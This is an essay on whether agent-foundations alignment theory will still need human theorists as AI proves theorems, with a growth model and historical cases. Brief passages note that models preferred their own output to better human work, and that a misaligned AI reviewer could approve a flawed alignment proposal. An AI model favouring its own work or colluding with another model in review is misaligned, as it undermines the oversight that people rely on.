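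The theorist might rule this out and also assume that the successor shares the parent's goals and knowledge and always takes the action it thinks best. Newcomb's problem is a counterexample to the seemingly obvious conclusion that the parent should then leave the successor alone, because a causal agent would want to change how its later self chooses. A model could find that counterexample if someone asked for one, but the theorist would still have to decide whether to give up causal reasoning, restrict the theorem to worlds without predictors, or change the definition of trust. That decision depends on what future AI systems will be like and which of their failures would be dangerous.

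### The case for needing fewer theorists

In August 2026 OpenAI used an early version of its Astra model to solve ten open problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's paper, puts the computing cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) took this to be the cost of each solution and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. Even at $2,000 each, a solution cost less than a MATS fellow's stipend for two weeks.

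Suppose, for illustration, that theorists spend 10% of their time choosing questions, 30% on definitions and 60% on proofs. If AI reduced the time they spend on proofs to zero, ten theorists could do the work that 25 did before. The field would then need fewer people for the same output, but it might have a use for more output. Kosoy's programme, for example, has problems that need researchers.

AI could also take over the definitions. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages centred on algebraic geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean. The agents had to keep its definitions consistent as well as check its theorems. At first, one of Axiom's Lean experts taught them a human sense of taste. Carina Hong, the company's chief executive, said they later developed it on their own.

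Another AI system, Gauss, took five days to finish formalising a famous proof about how to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Six mathematicians had worked on the formalisation for more than two years. But Gauss had their plan to follow, and its code needed months of human work before it was useful, according to El Colombiano's *Resuelve las matemáticas, resuelve todo*. Anthropic reported a similar drawback with its computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof has about 13 million lines, most of them machine-written, and is not yet in a form that Lean's community library would accept.

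These projects show that AI can translate mathematics that people have already written. If an AI gets a definition from the Stacks Project wrong, someone can find the mistake by comparing it with the original. A new definition of trust between agents can't be checked this way because there is no agreed definition to compare it with, so success at translation is only weak evidence that models can do what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did.

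There are early signs that models can also find their own questions. While attempting another task, Claude came across a new result about the Riemann zeta function. Anthropic says that Claude had subagents look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch, and downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already found it. It then offered to write the result up and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Recognising a new result in a field where novelty is fairly easy to check is a different skill from recognising that a question matters for the safety of future AI systems. Even in mathematics, Epoch AI relied on mathematicians' opinions to rank open problems by significance, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026).

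The speed at which AI learned to prove theorems is a reason to doubt that it will stop at proofs. In February, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer as saying that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. The blogger agreed, but warned that this could change quickly and compared AI to an early-career graduate student, and nine months later AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

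Hairer may still be right about new ideas. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. A co-author of the 2019 paper called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford similarly thinks that AI has widened the range of what people can prove, but not the range of ideas they can explore (El Mostrador, *La IA podría reescribir las matemáticas como las conocemos*, 2026).

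### Checking that a theorem answers the right question

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of a file, but, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains, it cannot confirm that this is the statement anyone wanted to prove. Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who found the Riemann Hypothesis proof with Claude, published it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's developers ran it through their checker and had "full confidence" in it by the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that he did not yet understand the proof and would have to do the work.

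People can use a safety theorem without understanding its proof if they understand its statement and assumptions. This helps a small field because the statement may fit on one page even when the proof takes thousands, though someone still has to read that page carefully and understand it.

For the invariant subspace problem, people could check that the Lean statement expressed the intended theorem. Anthropic states in its files that no machine compares the Lean statement with the paper, and it lists the differences, such as a factor of two in one estimate. The group Go Check Yourself then unfolded every definition in the Lean statement. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirms that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces, not the more general Banach spaces, where mathematicians had known counterexamples since the 1980s. The auditors knew what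 to look for because the problem had a standard statement.

Even a standard statement does not always prevent confusion. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thought the code did contain a solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

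A more serious dispute followed OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. The company presented this as part of a famous prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematician Peter Woit objected that OpenAI had answered an easier question than the one it advertised, because the official description of the problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence unless the solver also establishes further properties.

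Agent foundations has no official descriptions to settle whether a theorem uses the right definitions. If a model proved that some class of agents always builds safe successors, someone would still have to judge whether its definition of "safe" left out something dangerous. AFFINE's organisers base their case for training more people on this difficulty. They expect AI to keep improving fastest on well-specified problems with a clear way to check the answer, and to do worse on problems that nobody has yet framed properly. They also think it is very hard for people to evaluate intellectual work they could not do themselves. If they are right, progress on alignment would depend on people who understand the problem.

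AFFINE has an interest in this conclusion, since it trains such people, but other evidence supports part of it. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the organization's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious flaw in a judge of AI-written theory. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, similarly describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

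Epoch AI's tasks were not in agent foundations, and the next models may do better. But the results fit the employers' forecast that Connectors would become more valuable as AI took over routine work. They also suggest that proof-checking software will not close the gap by itself, because the models were weak at deciding what was worth doing and judging what was good.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the computer scientists who first proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, disagreed about what its refutation meant for researchers. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Impagliazzo feared AI might leave people mainly to verify its discoveries, while Paturi thought human creativity would remain central to guiding research. Even if Impagliazzo were right, theorists in agent foundations would have plenty to do,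 because verifying a result includes judging its definitions.

But easy access to AI proofs could make such judges harder to train. Soares, Demski and Garrabrant learned to judge definitions partly by trying to prove things with them. A beginner who hands every proof to a model might never learn which assumption the result depends on. In an open letter about AI in September 2026, 25 Fields medallists raised a related worry about mathematics as a whole. They valued famous problems because a solution used to mean that someone had found new ideas worth studying and teaching, and they feared that mass-produced answers would destroy the conditions in which such ideas develop. A careful teacher, however, could use a model to show a student, in one afternoon, ten ways a definition fails. No theory programme has published evidence on which effect is stronger.

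### Agent foundations with AI help

The most direct evidence from the field comes from Demski. In summer 2026, AFFINE's organisers quoted him as saying that Claude 4.8 was "over some sort of tipping point" for him and he felt able to keep making progress in a new way. The organisers added that Fable, a later Claude model, was much better than Opus 4.8 at technical mathematics.

These are impressions, and neither mentions a theorem or definition that a model contributed. But Demski has worked on tiling for more than a decade, so he is well placed to tell whether a tool helps. If he is right, AI may relieve one of the field's oldest problems, the time it takes researchers to find out that an idea is wrong. Discovering that a definition has absurd consequences might now take an hour instead of a month.

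A model has less prior work to build on in agent foundations than in most of mathematics. Claude's counterexample drew on OpenAI's construction, and Astra's result combined two earlier papers. Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University points out in El Mostrador that the solution to Navier–Stokes also followed an approach other mathematicians had developed for years. By contrast, Arb Research's catalogue lists only 14 works for agent foundations and tiling in 2025. A model can still borrow from the large literatures of logic, probability and economics. But the less a problem resembles anything in those subjects, the more a theorist will probably have to contribute.

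### What could make theory urgent

A ten- or twenty-year halt to AI development would make theory much more attractive, because it would remove MIRI's objection that the research was too slow. Kosoy argues that political efforts can only gain time and that someone must then use it. She considers her own programme the last best chance of solving the technical problem.

But a halt would also help experimental researchers, who could continue to study existing models without new ones making their results out of date. Soares and Yudkowsky would rather use the time to make people more intelligent. And a halt of a few months would do little for theory unless AI had made research in the field far faster than it has been so far.

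Theory might also become urgent if experimental methods failed on stronger systems. AFFINE's organisers complain that much current research is about controlling weak or moderately strong AI, not aligning superintelligence. If developers found that good behaviour in tests no longer predicted good behaviour in use, they would need another reason to trust a system, which an argument from known assumptions about how it reasons could provide.

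Even if such an argument were needed, the available theories might still be wrong. The critic of Altair's essay doubted that they would describe real AI systems, and that doubt would remain even if some experiments failed. Experimenters might also respond with better experiments, such as examining a model's internal workings instead of its answers. And if the experiments first failed on a system that was already dangerous, there might be no time left for theory either.

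The nearest development seems to be AI writing alignment proposals in large numbers. AFFINE's organisers think that people will hand the problem of aligning superintelligence to weaker AI systems by default, and models can already write mathematics papers by the hundred. Reading the proposals could take an enormous amount of work. According to GeekWeek, three experts spent ten days making OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis readable, or up to 30 person-days for one result. At that rate, 100 alignment proposals would take up to 3,000 person-days. Split among 28 full-time researchers, the high estimate of the field's size at the end of 2025, that is about 107 days of full-time work each. Split among nine, the low estimate, it is 333 days each, which is well over a working year.

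Most proposals would not need so much attention. Models could weed out the obvious failures, and Lean could check the proofs. Woit noted that within hours of the release of the Lean code for the Yang–Mills result, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of it. The judges would not all have to come from agent foundations. The reviewers of the 3-SAT result were experts in computational complexity, and a proposal about neural networks might need reviewers who study them.

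AI reviewers are much less useful if they favour AI-written work, as the models did in Epoch AI's tests. They are also a poor safeguard if the models themselves might be misaligned, because a reviewer with the same flaw as the author could approve a bad proposal. The few people who have worked on defining what an agent is, or when it can trust its successor, would be hard to replace as reviewers of proposals that depend on those definitions.

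### Mathematicians looking for other work

AI's success in mathematics may also give the field more potential recruits. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), by the MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Nearly all answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, so the mood may have worsened since. One concern Tasmin lists in *The AI dissenter viewpoint* is that early-career mathematicians will leave en masse within five years.

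Seventy per cent of 268 is about 190 people. If one in ten of them applied to Iliad, they would more than fill the 16 places on its April course. Many would already have the mathematical background that Iliad and Dovetail require, so even a few of them leaving universities could matter to a field this small.

But the 70% figure measures how people see their prospects, not what they want to do next. Someone who expects fewer academic jobs may still try to get one, or may prefer finance, software or a job at an AI company, all of which can offer better pay and more security than a three-month fellowship. Some may want nothing more to do with AI, while others may become interested in alignment because they have seen what the models can do.

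Those who do apply will have trained mainly to prove theorems, the part of the work that AI has made easy. That training is still useful, since years of proving things also teach people to notice when a definition is wrong. But it may not be enough, because theorists also need to keep the safety problem in mind, as MIRI found in 2013.

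## How long it would take to rebuild the field

If theory became urgent, a funder could find money within months, but training theorists would take years. The number of years depends mainly on how many people can teach and how many of their students stay in the field.

### A model of training and retention

Each year, a field keeps most of its researchers and gains some of the people it has trained:

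next year's researchers = this year's researchers × (1 − share who leave) + mentors × trainees per mentor × share who stay

Suppose agent foundations starts with 8 researchers, McAleese's estimate for 2025. Five of them each mentor three trainees a year, a quarter of the trainees stay in the field, and 10% of researchers leave each year. The mentoring, retention and departure figures are round numbers chosen for illustration.

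The five mentors train 15 people a year, of whom 3.75 stay on average. After one year the field has 8 × 0.9 + 3.75 = 10.95 researchers. After five years it has about 20. Growth slows because departures rise with the size of the field while the number of recruits stays the same. The field takes 13 years to reach 30 researchers and can never exceed 37.5, because at that size 3.75 people leave each year.

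Even this assumes that someone replaces every mentor who leaves. If mentors also leave at 10% a year and nobody replaces them, the field has 17 researchers after five years, peaks at about 18 after eight, and then shrinks.

The table changes one input at a time. In the delay rows, everyone who stays waits the stated time and then mentors three trainees per year.

| Change to the illustrative case | Researchers after 5 years | After 10 years |
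|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 27 |
| Half of trainees stay | 35 | 52 |
| An eighth of trainees stay | 12 | 15 |
| 10 mentors | 35 | 52 |
| 4 mentors | 17 | 22 |
| 5% of researchers leave each year | 23 | 35 |
| New researchers mentor after 5 years | 20 | 41 |
| New researchers mentor after 2 years | 26 | 93 |
| 2 research mathematicians also join each year | 28 | 40 |
| The same 2 a year, who mentor after 1 year | 35 | 71 |

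Over five years, doubling the number of mentors has the same effect as doubling the share of trainees who stay, because the model multiplies the two. Each mentor adds about three researchers by the end of that time. Over ten years, how soon recruits can teach matters most. With a two-year delay before recruits teach, the model projects 93 researchers, but this is optimistic because few fields turn every recruit into a mentor. If only half the recruits teach, the total is 54.

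Nobody knows what share of the new programmes' trainees will stay in the field. It is also uncertain how long trainees need before they can teach or mentor others. Bagiński went from being a fellow to running AFFINE's seminar in two years, but Altair still doubted his own ability to mentor after three years of research.

A funder could probably improve retention faster than it could add mentors. Mentors are scarce throughout AI safety, while some trainees leave only because they can't find a paid post. But employers also have to know whom to keep, and in its 2025 interviews MATS found that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision. A longer trial would help, though it would take more of a mentor's time.

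Recruiting research mathematicians could speed up the rebuilding if they quickly learned to teach the subject. If two joined each year and started mentoring after one year, the field would reach 35 people in five years, the same total as with five extra mentors. If they started mentoring after two years, it would reach 32. But MIRI found in 2013 that mathematical ability alone was not enough.

The model also counts every researcher equally. A programme could double its retention by keeping people who cannot choose a good problem, and its results in the model would look as good as if it had kept people who can. There is some historical evidence on how much the quality of the teachers matters.

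### What German mathematics lost in 1933

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934 it had driven out 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors, or 18%. Those driven out were younger than those who stayed and had produced 47% of the professors' recent work in leading journals, weighted by later citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while 15 of the 33 departments lost none.

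Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used these uneven losses as a natural experiment. Good students usually choose good departments, so their later success doesn't prove that the teaching helped them. But the dismissals suddenly changed the quality of some departments for reasons unrelated to their students' ability. Waldinger had data on all 690 people who earned a mathematics doctorate in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He compared the change in students' results at departments that lost professors with the change elsewhere. He measured a department's quality by the average citations to its professors' papers.

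| Outcome for a doctoral student | Average | Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations in their career | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of citations in their career | 11.2 | +6.3 |

A standard deviation measures how widely the departments differed in quality. The effects are large, each more than half the average in its row, and they lasted for the students' whole careers.

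Departments also suffered lasting losses. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects of the dismissals with those of Second World War bombing. Losing 10% of its scientific staff reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital, such as buildings, reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

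In a third study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that a department's quality strongly affected its doctoral students but not its professors' productivity. Professors depended more on good co-authors, wherever those people worked. This fits what happened after MIRI closed its team. Demski and Eisenstat continued their research without an institution and drew on each other's ideas, but newcomers lost a place to learn from them.

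The comparison is imperfect because most of the German professors fled abroad and could hardly supervise the students they left behind, whereas Demski still teaches. The German students also worked in a mature discipline with textbooks, journals and dozens of other departments. Waldinger measured how well those students did, not whether the discipline could survive. Germany still had 183 mathematics professors after the dismissals, so his results cannot show what happens to a subject with about five mentors worldwide.

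Citations are also a poorer measure of quality in agent foundations, where researchers publish much of their work as online essays and few people are qualified to cite it. Waldinger's results support the view that good teachers are hard to replace, but his percentages do not apply to theorists.

### Relearning how to build nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons design is closer in size to agent foundations. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design work stopped and nobody trained successors, later designers would partly have to reinvent the bomb, even if they had the old documents.

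MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers estimated that a newcomer with a physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers. They relied on computer programs, but one designer estimated that the programs accounted for at most 95% of the physics and sometimes only half, so designers needed judgment to know when to trust a result. A designer who tried to put this judgment into a classified textbook gave up because it was "too dynamic".

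The designers had some reason to exaggerate. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and saying that only experience with tests could keep weapons reliable helped their case. The Soviet bomb is evidence that doesn't depend on their word. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet physicists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. But much of that time went into producing plutonium in a country ruined by war, so missing skills explain only part of the delay.

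The United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992 and soon began to worry about losing its designers' skills. By 1995 its laboratories were compiling a secret archive of weapons know-how (Los Angeles Times, 1995). Los Alamos later set up a three-year course for people with doctorates and admitted about a dozen every two years. *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How* (Fialka) describes how the laboratory brought back John Richter, a retired designer who had designed 42 warheads, to lecture and write a textbook. Students had to work out the science behind changes that Richter had found by trial and error. Richter doubted that any computer program could contain all the secrets.

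#### Fogbank

In 2000 the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads began refurbishing the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The work required Fogbank, a classified material the agency had last made in the 1980s. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that the agency had kept few records of how Fogbank was made and that almost everyone who understood the process had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained from the original facilities.

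The agency allowed two years to relearn the process in a new factory, but the factory opened about a year late. In March 2007 engineers found problems with the final batches, and the first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The engineers eventually traced the problems to the new purification method, which removed too much of an impurity. The old method had left some in, and nobody had realised that a later production step depended on it. Better records of the old process would not have included this, because the original team had not known that the impurity mattered.

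The delay cost $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant and its technicians ready. Besides lost knowledge, GAO blamed an unrealistic construction schedule and the agency's failure to make full use of the pilot plant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation took GAO's findings as evidence that bad management mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff.

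#### How theory differs

Theorists have some advantages over weapons designers, since a proof needs no factory and, once written down, contains everything another mathematician needs to check it. If everyone in agent foundations retired tomorrow, a good graduate student could still learn the Löbian obstacle and logical induction from the published papers. Work in the field has also never stopped, so newcomers can still ask the original researchers questions. The closest parallel to Fogbank is MIRI's engineering research, because it is unpublished and some of the researchers have dispersed.

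In other ways theory would be harder to recover. The Soviet designers knew that the American bomb had worked, but a future theorist would not know whether the tiling problem has a satisfactory solution. A weapons designer could also explode a device and measure the result, whereas no test can show that a newcomer to agent foundations has learned to choose good definitions. MacKenzie similarly notes that nobody can be sure that modern archaeologists who have taught themselves to make stone tools do it the way Stone Age people did.

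The designers' five to ten years is therefore only a rough guide. Soares went from a reading list to a research job in about a year, so the first stage can be much faster in alignment theory. But mentors have to judge other people's definitions, and learning to do that probably takes longer.

### Why interpretability grew so much faster

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained neural networks, grew from a small speciality into one of the largest areas of AI safety within a few years. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists ten interpretability organisations, all founded in 2021 or later, with 122 full-time-equivalent staff in total. It lists 8 full-time-equivalent staff for agent foundations. Agent foundations would have to almost double every year to reach 122 in four years.

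The 122 is a rough figure. It includes 40 people at Anthropic, whose whole safety staff McAleese classified under interpretability, and 10 at Timaeus and Simplex, whose work is partly theoretical. It leaves out Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which he classified elsewhere. Some of the 122 had worked on the subject before their organisations existed. Even if the true number were half as large, the growth would far exceed anything in the illustrative case.

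Interpretability had several advantages that would raise the inputs of the model together:

| Advantage | Interpretability | Agent foundations | Input it improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Public models and free software for inspecting them | Proof assistants, which check proofs but not definitions | Trainees per mentor |
| Quick results | An experiment can fail or succeed in an afternoon | A definition may take months to fail | Delay before mentoring |
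| Employers | AI companies, start-ups and university groups | A few small groups, mostly on short grants | Share who stay |
| Ready recruits | Programmers who already know machine learning | Mathematicians who must also learn the safety problem | Delay before mentoring |

One interpretability mentor can supervise more people than one theory mentor, and those people can teach others sooner, because they can test ideas without taking up a mentor's time. Suppose a student thinks that a particular pattern of activity inside a model makes it answer in French. The student can suppress the pattern and see whether the model switches to English. If nothing changes, the idea was probably wrong. A student who proposes a new definition of trust between agents usually needs an experienced theorist to find a case where it fails.

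Employers mattered at least as much. Anthropic accounts for about a third of the 122, and the start-up Goodfire for another 29. People who finished an interpretability fellowship could apply for permanent jobs, which encouraged others to start one. Six of the ten organisations date from 2024, after fellowships had trained many people in the subject over several years.

Agent foundations could gain some of these advantages. Students can already use theorem-proving AI to learn that a conjecture is false, which used to take a mentor's time. If this let each mentor take six trainees instead of three, the illustrative field would again reach 35 in five years. Resolution might also come to employ many theorists, though not many beginners.

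Fast growth also doesn't measure how much a field has discovered. Agent foundations could expand quickly by accepting easier problems, as some of Mayer's students did, without gaining more people who can work on the difficult ones. The growth of interpretability shows that AI safety can train and employ many researchers when a subject suits beginners, but it gives less reason to expect the same speed in a subject that doesn't suit them.

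### Ways to preserve the capacity, and their cost

Waiting for an emergency would make rebuilding slower. If the field trained nobody for five years and lost 10% of its people each year, it would have about five researchers and three mentors left. Training at the original rate per mentor for the next five years would then bring it to only 12 researchers, instead of the 20 it could have reached by starting immediately with five mentors.

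Funders can preserve different parts of the field's capacity, but few organisations publish the costs. The amounts below are estimates based on known rates of pay and simple assumptions.

| What it preserves | Measure | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment and the ability to teach | Posts for five senior theorists | $360,000 to $1 million a year |
| Established results and methods | Six months of one researcher's time to extend or update a written course | Up to $60,000 |
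| Open problems and failed attempts | Ten detailed write-ups, at two months each | Up to $200,000 |
| A place for the subject to continue | University positions | No published figure for this field |

Posts for senior people come first because everything else in the model depends on mentors. The low estimate is based on the $6,000 a month that Principles of Intelligence pays at the bottom of its scale for established researchers. The high estimate is based on the roughly $400,000 that Kosoy spent in a year at CORAL, which has two researchers. A post would need to last several years and leave time for teaching. A one-year research grant keeps a theorist in the field but also gives them a reason to avoid students, who slow down the work the next grant will depend on.

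The people mentors train would also need funded positions. In the illustrative case, 20 researchers at $80,000 each would cost $1.6 million a year, about 1% of Resolution's $160 million grant. Finding a funder who will pay for years without early results is a bigger obstacle than the amount.

A written course is cheap and can reach thousands of people. Iliad has already published one, so the remaining work is to keep it current and extend its single day on agent foundations. The course would save mentors from explaining Löb's theorem to every newcomer. But Los Alamos had a three-year course and still wanted Richter to teach it, and alignment theorists probably need at least as much personal guidance as its students.

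Failed attempts are the easiest knowledge to lose, because journals rarely publish them. A short paper gives the definition that worked, but a student learning to choose definitions would gain more from seeing the ones that failed and why. The estimate of two months per write-up is based on the time MIRI spent on its paper about the Löbian obstacle, and the pay is based on Principles of Intelligence's top rate of $10,000 a month. Publishing recordings would cost even less. For example, a paid editor could prepare Demski's unreleased recordings of his weekly meetings.

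Even complete records would miss some things. The Fogbank team could not record the importance of an impurity it had never noticed, and a theorist may not know why a definition feels wrong. The arrangement between Duleba and Wentworth is promising because her questions may draw out assumptions he would not have thought to mention. A funder could pay for a few more such pairs while the senior researchers are still available.

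University positions are the slowest measure but could last the longest. A professor can supervise doctoral students for decades, and a permanent post protects the work from a sponsor's change of mind, which ended MIRI's team. The Alignment Project, a government fund, pays an average of £450,000 per academic project, but this temporary funding doesn't create permanent posts. Universities also hire largely on publications in recognised journals, which many of the field's best-known researchers lack.

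Keeping a university post after its holder leaves doesn't always preserve the subject. After 1933, German universities took years to fill most of their vacant mathematics chairs, partly because suitable mathematicians were scarce and partly because states refused to pay a successor while the dismissed professor still drew a pension. A university that loses its only specialist in agent foundations could also give the job to someone in another field. Having two theorists in the same department would be safer, because if one left, the other could continue to supervise students while the university looked for a replacement.
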